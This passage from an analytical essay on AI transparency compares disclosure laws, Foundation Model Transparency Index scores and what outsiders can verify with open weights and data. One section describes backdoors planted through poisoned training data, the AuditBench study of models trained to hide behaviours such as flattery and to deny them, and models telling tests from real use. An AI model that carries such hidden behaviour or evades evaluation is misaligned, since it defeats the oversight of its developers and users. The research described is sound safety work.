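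The enforcement gap opens when nobody has the means or the motive to make companies comply. Advocates often compare AI disclosure to the nutrition labels on food, and Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt because food labelling has been poorly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. AI disclosures are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in food but nobody has a reliable way to determine what a model was trained on. A model may have memorised a passage that no one can get it to repeat, and it can also produce a passage word for word that was never in its training data.

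AB 2013 has most of the weaknesses of the food laws. It assigns no agency to enforce it and sets no standard form. Enforcement would most likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can also sue, but they must show that they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is hard for an author whose real complaint is that the developer used her book.

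A developer with something to hide may therefore be better off staying silent. In 2025 Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. Penalties under AB 2013 would reach that sum only after 600,000 violations, each fined at the maximum. The EU's fines are a stronger deterrent, but 3% of turnover reaches $1.5 billion only for a company with annual sales of at least $50 billion.

Shen and colleagues recommend that a law name one responsible agency, give it enough money and staff, and set penalties in proportion to the harm. They also advise against requiring disclosure of facts that no one can check, unless the law creates a way to check them. The AI Act does well on naming a responsible agency and on penalties, but the AI Office still has no simple way to tell whether a summary is complete.

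Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists ideas that might help, on which the Commission has asked for views: independent audits, stricter record-keeping and a rebuttable presumption, tied to the transparency duties, that a developer used a protected work. The presumption looks the most promising because it would discourage developers from withholding information. A developer that withheld its summary would have to prove that it hadn't used a particular novel, and it has the records to do so. The Commission stresses that it does not yet prefer any of these ideas.

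The impact gap arises when companies disclose accurately but nothing changes. Readers may not understand the disclosures. Shen and colleagues mention that American home buyers receive 50 different disclosure forms with a federal home loan, and that the forms haven't curbed predatory lending. Readers may also have no alternative. If every capable model was trained on the same scrape of the web, a customer who objects to the practice can't punish it by switching. For this reason, Shen and colleagues want laws to put disclosures in a standard format on a single website, where journalists, academics and non-profits can compare them on the public's behalf. Blankvoort and colleagues want something similar from the AI Office.

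Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After US law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because a company risks little by declaring an ingredient too often. AB 2013 encourages the same response, since it requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted or personal data. Almost any developer that trains on the open web can truthfully answer yes to both, so an author learns nothing from the answer.

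## Whether developers who publish weights disclose more

The companies behind the July letter say open weights make AI more transparent, and the EU exempts many open models from documentation requirements partly because it assumes the same. If they are right, developers who publish weights should disclose more about their models than developers who don't. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available check on this, because its researchers apply the same 100 indicators to every developer they cover.

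The 2025 edition, by Wan and Klyman, is still the latest. The Brazilian magazine Exame treated it as current in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The scores describe the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4, so they don't cover what developers disclose with their newer models.

### How the researchers scored the companies

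Thirty-four of the indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost. Thirty cover the model itself and its release, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles incidents. Each indicator has a written standard. For example, a company gets the point for abilities only if it lists the skills it deliberately trained for in post-training, so it doesn't get the point for saying that a language model can generate text.

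The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on their own models. The researchers used public documents to write reports for six others that they thought too important to leave out. They also had an AI agent, a program that searches and reads on its own, look for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators for each company, and missed information they had found on eight. So even people who knew what to look for overlooked a good deal of what these companies had published.

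Two researchers then separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company could then correct or add to its report, and these changes raised the average score by almost ten points. The high agreement shows that the standards are clear enough for two people to apply consistently, but not that the companies' statements are true.

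| Company | Model | Weights published | Customers | Who wrote the report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Businesses | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Businesses | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Businesses | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Both | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Both | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Businesses | Company | 39 |
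| OpenAI | o3 | No | Both | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Both | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Consumers | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Both | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | Both | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Consumers | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Both | Researchers | 14 |

The published average score of 40.69 matches only scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, although Wan and Klyman's text gives 43 and 28 in places. Stanford HAI also gives 31 for Meta, and the Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), confirms the scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

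Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. On average they earned 9.2 of the 34 points in this area. IBM earned all 34, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Only IBM (about $10 million) and Writer ($7 to $8 million) said what their models cost to build. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed no key facts about environmental impact. No company reported how much its training and test data overlapped, and none published enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of its safeguards. Every company published its terms of use and a log of changes to its model.

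### How much transparency declined

The average score was 37 when the Index began in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) applied the same indicators to 14 developers and reported an average of 58. The average fell to 41 in 2025.

Much of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and then published them. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these disclosures were simple, such as confirmation that a company had used no human labour to create training data.

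The scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable either. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new and only 9 are unchanged. The researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and they deliberately made some harder to meet. Five developers also left the Index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years lost five or six points on average, according to the changes Wan and Klyman report, while the headline figure fell 17 points.

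That smaller decline would have been larger without IBM, which rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which rose from 56 to 72. The other seven companies' scores fell, including Mistral's from 55 to 18, Meta's from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's from 49 to 35. Harder indicators can't explain all of the decline, because some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its next model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but later stopped naming one.

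Meta published its flagship's weights in both years, while Mistral did so only in 2024. Mistral's score for what went into its model fell by 15 points, to zero, as supporters of open release would expect of a company that stopped publishing weights. But Mistral also stopped writing its own report for the Index that year, which could account for some of the drop. Meta kept publishing weights and writing its own reports, and it still lost almost half its score. It released Llama 4's weights without a technical report, and it didn't list the behaviours it had trained the model to avoid, though it had done so for Llama 2.

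### Open and closed developers overall

The five developers that published their flagship's weights averaged 50 points, and the eight that didn't averaged 35. Most of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open average falls to about 39. The median score is lower for the open developers, at 32, than for the closed ones, at 37.

If the best open developer is removed from the comparison, the best closed one, Writer, should also be removed. The closed average then falls to about 30, and the open group still leads by about nine points. When every open developer is paired with every closed one, the open developer scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs, or 60%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With only 13 companies, which the researchers chose for their importance and not at random, a difference that small is weak evidence of a general difference between open and closed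 developers.

Wan and Klyman conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. They point out that in all three editions the top scorer had published its weights and the bottom scorer hadn't. Their conclusion is fair, but the correlation depends heavily on two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 80.5. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30, below the average for closed developers. Wan and Klyman call those three arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, so a firm choosing an open model that year was likely to consider one of theirs.

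### What open developers disclose

The total score adds up very different kinds of information, from the number of chips used in training to the company's policy on whistleblowers. Wan and Klyman publish each company's score on 15 larger topics, which makes it possible to see where the open developers lead. These are the average shares of the available points:

| Topic (number of indicators) | 5 open developers | Open without IBM | 8 closed developers |
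|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring training data (12) | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| Contents of the training data (5) | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Computing power (9) | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Model information (4) | 80% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Access to the model (4) | 60% | 50% | 28% |
| Capabilities (4) | 60% | 56% | 28% |
| Risks (5) | 40% | 25% | 27.5% |
| The model's own safeguards (5) | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Release (8) | 72.5% | 66% | 67% |
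| Usage data (5) | 20% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Impact (7) | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Policy on the model's behaviour (4) | 80% | 75% | 59% |
| Acceptable-use policy (5) | 64% | 60% | 72.5% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model (5) | 64% | 55% | 82.5% |

The widest gap is in model information, and this one doesn't depend on IBM. The topic covers the model's basic properties (such as its size), its architecture in detail, the models it derives from, and how much time and computing power it needs for a specified task. All five open developers disclosed the first three. No closed developer described its model's architecture in detail, and six of the eight got no points on the topic. Open developers did better on capabilities too. All five said which skills they had trained for in post-training, but only two closed developers, Amazon and Writer,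 did.

Open developers' lead on training data and computing power is less secure. On acquiring data, AI21 Labs scored 92% and IBM 100%, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 22%, not far above the closed developers' 18%. A company can also disclose what it took to build a model without releasing its weights, as Writer did in earning every point on computing power, including those for energy and water use.

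If IBM is excluded, open developers no longer lead closed ones on disclosing risks. Only four companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models: IBM and AI21 Labs, which are open, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which are closed. Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 were released with open weights but without risk test results that met the Index's standard. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, scored zero on risks, model safeguards and monitoring.

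Closed developers score 40% on the model's own safeguards and open developers score 32%, but almost all of that gap comes from one indicator, which covers what the company does to stop people stealing or leaking the weights. Such protection hardly matters if the company gives the weights away. IBM and AI21 Labs earned the point anyway, but the other three open developers didn't. Without this indicator, open developers score 30% and closed ones 31%.

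The closed developers' lead on monitoring, 45% against 40%, is also small, but it is harder to explain away because open developers can do everything being scored. The indicators cover whether the company pays people who find flaws, tells outsiders how to report them, promises not to sue good-faith researchers, discloses incidents and works with governments. IBM did all of this, but DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero, and Meta scored two out of seven.

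Most of open developers' overall lead comes from the technical topics. On the 30 indicators in the first four rows of the table, open developers met 14.6 on average and closed developers met 4.4, which accounts for about ten of the 15 points between the two groups. On the 27 indicators about risks, safeguards, monitoring and acceptable use, closed developers led by about one and a half points. Openness is therefore associated with more disclosure about how a developer built a model and what the model consists of, but hardly at all with disclosure about what might go wrong. The technical information can help an engineer estimate the model's running costs, but the firm with Spanish-speaking customers needs information about risks, and choosing an open developer does little to improve its chances of getting it.

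### Points that come with the weights

Open developers get some of their points just by publishing the weights. One indicator is whether the weights are public. Two others cover the model's basic properties and its architecture, which a developer can hardly withhold after releasing the weights because people need them to run the model. All five open developers got these three points. Among the closed developers, only Writer got any of them, for its model's basic properties.

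Without these three indicators, the gap between the averages shrinks from 15 points to about 12. The effect is larger within a single topic. On access to the model, the open developers lead by 60% to 28%, but by only 47% to 37.5% without the indicator on weights.

These points do represent useful information, and a supporter of open release could reasonably say that the whole benefit is that publishing weights makes some facts public whether the company likes it or not. But the points aren't evidence that companies willing to publish weights are more forthcoming in general.

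### Who the customers are

Companies that sell mainly to businesses have a larger lead in the Index than open developers do. Wan and Klyman classified each company by how it sells its model. One with only a mobile app counts as selling to consumers, one with only an API of its own counts as selling to businesses, and one with both counts as mixed. The four that sell to businesses average 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven mixed companies and 22.5 for the two that sell to consumers. Combining this with openness gives the following averages:

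| | Weights published | Weights withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to businesses | 80.5 (IBM, AI21 Labs) | 55.5 (Writer, Amazon) |
| Sells to consumers or to both | 30 (DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba) | 28 (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Midjourney, xAI) |

Among companies that sell to consumers, or to both consumers and businesses, those that publish weights score almost the same as those that don't. Among companies that sell only to businesses, the open developers score well ahead, but there are only two companies in each group. Selling to businesses also doesn't guarantee a high score, since Amazon scored 39.

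Wan and Klyman suggest that business customers' demand for assurances explains the gap, and IBM advertises its models partly on this basis. In *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, IBM Research says that transparency guided the project from the start. This account is self-promotional, but it fits the commercial incentive.

The scoring rules may also help companies that sell to businesses. One indicator covers which of the company's products supplied user data for training. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM got the point by saying that, as a seller to businesses, it doesn't train its Granite models on customers' prompts. A company can also get a point by admitting that it lacks some information and naming who has it, such as a cloud provider. These rules are fair, because a reader learns something from a clear "no". But a company that collects little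 user data can earn such points more easily than one that runs a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, which would have to list its sources.

The size of the model may matter too. IBM and Writer spent about $10 million or less on their models, and Wan and Klyman note that the developers of the models thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about that computing power. A company competing for the top of the market has more reason to guard its methods. Anthropic, for instance, cited its competitive position and intellectual property when it withheld information on 27 indicators.

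### Who wrote the report

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers seven companies that wrote their own reports and six whose reports the researchers prepared. The first group averaged 54 points and the second averaged 25. One likely reason is that a company can disclose facts that outsiders could not have found, such as how it organises the teams that build its model. On 59% of the indicators about what went into the model, only companies that had written their own reports got a point.

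Another possible reason is that companies willing to write a report are more transparent in other ways. Wan and Klyman tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the weights or the terms of use, so writing a report could not raise a company's score on them. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that wrote reports therefore seem somewhat more open in general, though by much less than their total scores suggest.

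Three of the five open developers wrote their own reports, as did four of the eight closed ones, so the two groups made a similar effort. Among developers that wrote reports, the open ones average 64 and the closed ones 47. Among the rest, the open ones average 29 and the closed ones 23. Open developers therefore lead in both comparisons, but IBM again accounts for most of their lead among those that wrote reports. Without IBM, the open average in that group is 48.5, less than two points above the closed average.

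IBM took the exercise unusually seriously. The researchers gave examples of satisfactory answers to every company that wrote a report, and Wan and Klyman observe that IBM's answers almost always follow the examples' format. The examples made the answers easier to compare, and IBM still had to supply the facts, though some might call providing examples coaching. IBM is a partner of the Stanford institute that houses the Index. The researchers disclose the relationship and say it didn't affect the scores. They publish each company's report with its score so that others can check.

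The three companies with the top scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses and wrote their own reports, and two of them publish weights. With so few companies, nobody can separate the effects of these traits. Selling to businesses seems the most convincing explanation, because it also accounts for Writer, which discloses a lot but keeps its weights private.

### The open developers that the Index leaves out

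The Index may also understate what open release can achieve because it covers only companies, on the grounds that universities and non-profits naturally have different practices. This leaves out most fully open projects, including Apertus and Olmo. Those teams publish much of what most companies in the Index withheld, such as training code, so including them would probably have raised the open average.

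Some companies that publish weights are missing as well. Nvidia and Microsoft, which publishes the weights of its Phi models, declined to take part, and Stability AI, which makes image models, didn't reply. Companies that declined gave reasons such as being too busy or not considering themselves AI developers. If companies that disclose little were more likely to decline, the sample makes the industry look more transparent than it is, but it is unclear whether this bias favors the open group or the closed one.

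The omission of fully open projects matters more to the question of whether the public learns more from open developers. IBM was the only company in the Index to release its model's training code, while the other four that published weights did not. The 2025 scores therefore mostly reflect companies that publish weights and little else, and the case for fully open release doesn't depend on how those companies behave.

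### How release choices have changed since

The most common kinds of release provide little beyond access. Among the notable models that Stanford's 2026 AI Index tracked in 2025, API access was the most common kind of release, and most models came without training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so it had no reason to exaggerate the gap. Its report praises the Swiss project for releasing everything, which suggests that the developers of the sixteen could have released more if they had wanted to.

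Some companies have moved between the two groups. Mistral, which the Index scored as a closed developer, has published the weights of its Large 4 model, and Moonshot has published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

Meta now appears to both release open weights and sell access to models as a service. It released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and is presumably the major US laboratory that Mozilla reports returned to open weights that summer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta also sells Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens. Companies usually charge by the token when they run a model as a service.

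These changes make it harder to sort companies into open and closed, since the Index classifies each one by a single flagship model. If Mistral had counted as open in 2025 and Meta as closed, with every score unchanged, the open average would have been 47 and the closed average 36.5. That gap of 11 points would have been about a quarter smaller than the one the researchers found.

The next edition may show whether law affects what companies disclose more than release choices do. Wan and Klyman matched their training data indicators to the EU's template, and they expect scores on that topic to rise as companies publish the summaries the AI Act requires of both open and closed developers.

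## What outsiders can learn from weights, data and code

The Index measures what companies tell the public, but outsiders can also examine a model themselves. What they can learn depends on whether they can only query it through a service, have its weights, or have its weights, training data and code.

Michaelov and colleagues list the kinds of conclusions researchers draw about models and work out how much access each kind requires. They write for scientists, but a firm choosing a model wants to draw several of the same conclusions.

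| Conclusion | Through a service | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model did this at least once | Yes | Yes |
| The model gets this share of cases right | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| One model is better than another | Only if the tester can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes |
| A general ability or weakness explains the results | Only if the tester can also see more than the text of the answers | Yes |
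| A particular mechanism inside the model produces the behaviour | No | Sometimes, because the tester may also need the data or training code |

A single recorded example proves that a chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose, even if nobody gets the same answer again. Establishing how often it does so is much harder when outsiders can only reach the chatbot through a service, because the claim also has to hold for future customers.

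### Testing through a service

A customer of a closed model can send it any input and read the output. That is enough to run a benchmark or estimate an error rate in Spanish, but the result may soon be out of date.

In 2023 outside researchers tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could tell if a number was prime. Michaelov and colleagues report that accuracy varied by up to 60% between the March and June versions. The researchers found this serious limitation in a closed product just by querying both versions. OpenAI has not always announced changes to ChatGPT, so a firm that had tested the March version might not have known to test again in June. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat that part of the work or look for the cause.

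The cause would have been hard to find anyway, because changes to the provider's hidden instructions, filters or other software can also change the answers. For instance, a system that can call a calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model alone. The provider also chooses how the service picks each word from the model's probabilities, and rarely discloses the method. This matters a lot to a researcher comparing two language models, but less to the firm with Spanish-speaking customers, which buys the whole service and mostly needs to know how often it is wrong.

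A firm that uses a language model would like to know which answers are doubtful. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, but most services return only the text, or the probabilities of a few tokens. Suppose a doctor asks for a diagnosis and wants to know how much more probable the model's first choice was than its second. The doctor can ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it gives isn't guaranteed to reflect those probabilities, because a model can't read its own probabilities directly.

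Researchers have the same problem with subtler tests. In one, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something else. Testers who can see the model's probabilities can check whether it rates "leaves", which is unusual but possible, above "water", which is impossible. The model's text output shows only the ending it rates most likely, not how it ranks these two.

Providers could remove some of these obstacles by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that they are doing so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this.

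Customers also have to trust that the provider is running the model it advertises. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that customers can look for signs of a substituted model by comparing patterns in the answers, but can't inspect the model itself. All four researchers work at ETH Zurich, which helps to lead the fully open Apertus project, so their doubts about full openness, discussed below, don't come from a commercial rival.

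Even so, closed services can reveal more than their developers intend. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which outsiders recovered passages of a closed model's training data just by querying it. Because hundreds of millions of people use these products, a harmful behaviour is worth reporting even if the tester can't explain it.

### Testing with the weights

Testers who save a model's weights can keep testing the same version, but they still need to record the hardware and software they use, because both can affect the results. They don't necessarily need an expensive computer, because hosting companies rent out access to open-weight models, and research services in the United States and Europe let researchers read the internal states of widely used ones for free.

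The weights also let testers see all the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. Suppose the firm finds that its model assigns a low probability to its answer in 500 of its 2,000 Spanish cases a month, and that these include 120 of the 160 errors. Staff could then catch three-quarters of the errors by checking a quarter of the cases. The firm would first have to confirm, on cases with known answers, that low probabilities go with mistakes, but it could run that test itself.

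Testers with the weights can also train the model further. This matters for safety because people can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a test of the original version reveals little about what a determined person could do with it. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers should test on the assumption that someone will tamper with the model. Outsiders can run the same test when a developer hasn't. If a developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability, outsiders can also train the model a little more and see whether the ability comes back. Cheap methods of removal are unreliable and sometimes only hide the ability better. Further training can't, however, raise a model's abilities arbitrarily far beyond what its original training allows.

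Much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of language models came from experiments on open-weight models. Some of the attacks they found also work on closed models, so the developers of closed models benefit from this research too.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights, so someone who tampers with a model can hide a backdoor in it, meaning that its behaviour changes only when a particular phrase appears. The model might behave normally in every test, because testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to type it. The tamperer could be the developer, one of its employees, or a stranger who plants text on websites where developers collect training data.

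Zingg and colleagues report that a few documents planted in the training data can be enough to create a backdoor, and that theorists have shown backdoors can be made undetectable even to someone with the full weights. Practical detectors find some kinds of tampering but often miss alterations that have no trigger phrase.

There is some experimental evidence on how well testers find less extreme hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

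With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit this way, but helped little or not at all on the others. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58%. It used a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, outside the usual conversation format.

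That tool doesn't look inside the model, but it does require the tester to control the raw text that reaches the model. Anyone with the weights has that control, which a chat service may not allow. The weights may therefore help testers most by letting them bypass the provider's software.

Even the best tool, with ten guesses per attempt, failed 42% of the time on behaviours that often appeared in the models' ordinary answers. Presumably a more capable investigator would do better, and a behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase would be harder to find. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

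Tampering that happens after release is easier to catch. A stranger can alter a popular model and upload it to a convincing imitation of the original site. Users can protect themselves by comparing the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published, though not everyone knows to do this.

### What the training data adds

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu et al., 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that a model's weights don't link back to its training data. Someone who has only the weights therefore can't look up whether the model was trained on a particular text, which makes benchmark scores hard to interpret.

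Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions were also in a model's training data, a train-test overlap of 20%. The model correctly answers 190 of those 200 questions (95%) and 480 of the other 800 (60%), so the developer reports a score of 67%. A rival with no overlap scores 64%. A customer comparing the two scores will choose the first model, although the second is probably better at questions it hasn't seen.

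A customer who knows only the score can't work out the 60%. Even if they somehow knew that the model gets 95% of familiar questions right, the same 67% could arise in many ways:

| Questions that were in the training data | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% |
| 100 | 63.9% |
| 200 | 60.0% |
| 300 | 55.0% |
| 400 | 48.3% |

Access to a model's weights hardly helps outsiders find out which benchmark questions were in its training data. Suppose a model got 670 benchmark questions right and had seen 200 of the benchmark's questions in training. A researcher with the weights could rerun the benchmark and see which 670 the model got right, but not which 200 it had seen. Statistical methods for guessing whether a text was in the training data are generally weak on large models, and Zingg and colleagues say that access to the weights improves them only slightly. The researcher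 could write 1,000 new questions of the same kind. But if the model got about 60% of them right, either the overlap or harder new questions could explain the lower result, so the researcher still could not correct the published score.

With the training data, the researcher can search for each of the 1,000 questions, find the 200, and score the model on the rest.

This correction assumes that the 200 questions are no easier than the others. If the model would have got 75% of them right without seeing them first, a fair score for the whole test would be 63%, not 60%. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, gives a real example of this problem. It estimates that 24% of the questions in the benchmark MMLU appear word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's second generation of models, compared with 1% for the first generation. OLMo 2's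 smaller model scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest.

But a Llama model, whose training data Meta hasn't published, also did better on the same questions, by 10.9 points in science and technical subjects and 14.2 in the humanities. The questions may have leaked into Meta's data too, or been easier. The Gaperon team doesn't claim to know which. For OLMo 2, researchers can at least check how many of the questions appeared in its training data.

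### What outsiders found in Olmo 3

Outsiders have used open data to find a flaw that the developer hadn't reported. The Allen Institute published a score for its Olmo 3 model on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data the institute had released. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and looked for the training texts closest to each puzzle. They found that the data for the last stage of post-training contained exact copies of at least 495 of the puzzles.

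Processing all the post-training data but only 1% of the pre-training data took about two days on eight high-end chips, which a small research group could manage.

The model scored 18% after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second, and 32.9% after the stage that included the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably explain the last rise of 4.5 points. They found no copies in the data for the second stage, so they attribute the earlier rise to better reasoning. The copies clearly didn't give the model all the answers, since it still failed two-thirds of the puzzles.

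Dropping the copied puzzles wouldn't give a reliable score either. About 70% of the larger puzzles had copies, and larger puzzles tend to be harder, so the remaining puzzles would be an easier test. The institute has since corrected the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for overlap that is harder to remove, where a training text poses the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one such match in Olmo 3's data for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP, and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. When they reproduced the filters that developers had described for recent models, no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these matches. An AI model judged which texts were equivalent, but the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand and think it missed more matches than it wrongly included.

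Training on reworded test questions can raise a model's score even on test questions that were not in its training data. The researchers reworded half of a set of murder-mystery puzzles and mixed them into the training data of three models, at a rate based on what they had found for MBPP. All three scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without the reworded puzzles. In the 1,000-question example, the 60% on the 800 unseen questions might therefore also be too high, and a search for exact copies wouldn't reveal it.

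They found these problems because the Allen Institute had published its data, and they warn readers not to assume that Olmo 3 is unusually bad. A buyer who chooses a model with secret data over Olmo 3 for this reason won't know how much overlap that model has. If many buyers do this, developers will have a reason to keep their data secret.

### Experiments on fully open models

Researchers can also use fully open models to check their own tools. *Test of Time* (2025) examined whether a statistical method could identify the training documents behind a model's answer. The researchers chose 40 scientific papers that they knew were in OLMo 2's training data, placed them among 10,000 training documents, and asked the model questions about them. The method ranked the right paper among the three most influential documents every time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only a quarter of the time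 for questions written by an AI model. If the model's training data had been unpublished, the researchers couldn't have checked whether the method was right.

If outsiders have the training code too, they can change the data, train a new model and compare the two. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) tests whether a method of choosing training text raised benchmark scores only because it picked text containing test questions. The first check scored the existing models again without the questions that overlapped with the training text. The second deleted every document that shared a sequence of 13 words or word fragments with the tests, chose training text again from what was left, and trained new models from scratch. The improvement remained in both checks.

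Unlike a simple search, an experiment like this shows how a model performs when it hasn't seen the questions. But these models had only 1.34 billion parameters and were trained on 70 billion tokens. The first version of Apertus was trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, and few outsiders could afford to repeat that.

Other developers can also build on the published parts. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that the chipmaker AMD trained using adapted OLMo code and public datasets. One dataset in the second training stage came from OLMo 2, and AMD designed that stage partly to improve the model's MMLU score. Anyone who knows that MMLU questions turned up in OLMo 2's data therefore has a reason to check that score. If AMD had published only the weights, nobody outside the company would have known about the connection.

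### Checking the developer's account

All of this depends on the published data being the data the developer used. Finding a test question in it is good evidence of overlap, but finding none doesn't rule overlap out, because the developer may have omitted some of the data.

Users can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and confirming that the result matches the published version bit for bit. But training a model twice on the same data gives different weights because the process involves some randomness, so even an outsider who could afford to repeat the whole run couldn't expect an exact match.

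Partial retraining offers a rougher check. An outsider takes one of the published checkpoints, runs the published code on the next stretch of data, and sees whether the result resembles the next checkpoint. This could expose a developer whose account was badly wrong, but it is less likely to expose a small change. If the developer departed from its account in one stretch out of 100, an outsider who retrains five at random has a 5% chance of including that stretch. Even then, a few added documents might not change the result enough to notice.

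Better methods exist for small models. Researchers have made a model with a billion parameters whose training outsiders can verify, but the method requires a lot of computing from the person checking and isn't yet efficient enough for the largest models. In another approach, attested training, secure hardware signs a record of the code, data and resulting weights, which outsiders can compare with what the developer published. They then have to trust the chipmaker instead of the developer, and so far the approach has worked only for small models and for further training of existing ones.

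Zingg and colleagues compare what users must take on trust with closed models and with fully open ones. The middle column here follows from the rest of their analysis.

| Developer's claim | Through a service | With the weights | With weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are using the model we tested | Trust, with some indirect checks | Can check | Can check |
| The test questions weren't in the training data | Trust | Trust | Can search for copies, but must trust that the data is complete |
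| We trained the model in the way we describe | Trust | Trust | Partial check by retraining |
| Nobody planted hidden behaviour | Trust, apart from testing the answers | Mostly trust | Mostly trust |

Outsiders may not be able to examine everything that shaped a model, even if it is fully open. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and a model can inherit traits from the one that wrote its examples. Apertus was trained partly on answers that other models generated and an AI judge helped score. Outsiders can read the examples, but may not be able to find out how the models that produced them were made.

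Zingg and colleagues conclude that full openness doesn't remove the need to trust the developer. They are right about deliberate deception, but their conclusion matters less for honest mistakes, which are probably much more common. For example, the Allen Institute wasn't hiding the copied puzzles, and outsiders found them by searching the data without retraining anything.

### The costs of publishing everything

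Publishing training data adds to a developer's copyright risk, because an author who finds her book in the data has proof that the developer collected it. Zingg and colleagues say that legal uncertainty has already led developers to release less training data.

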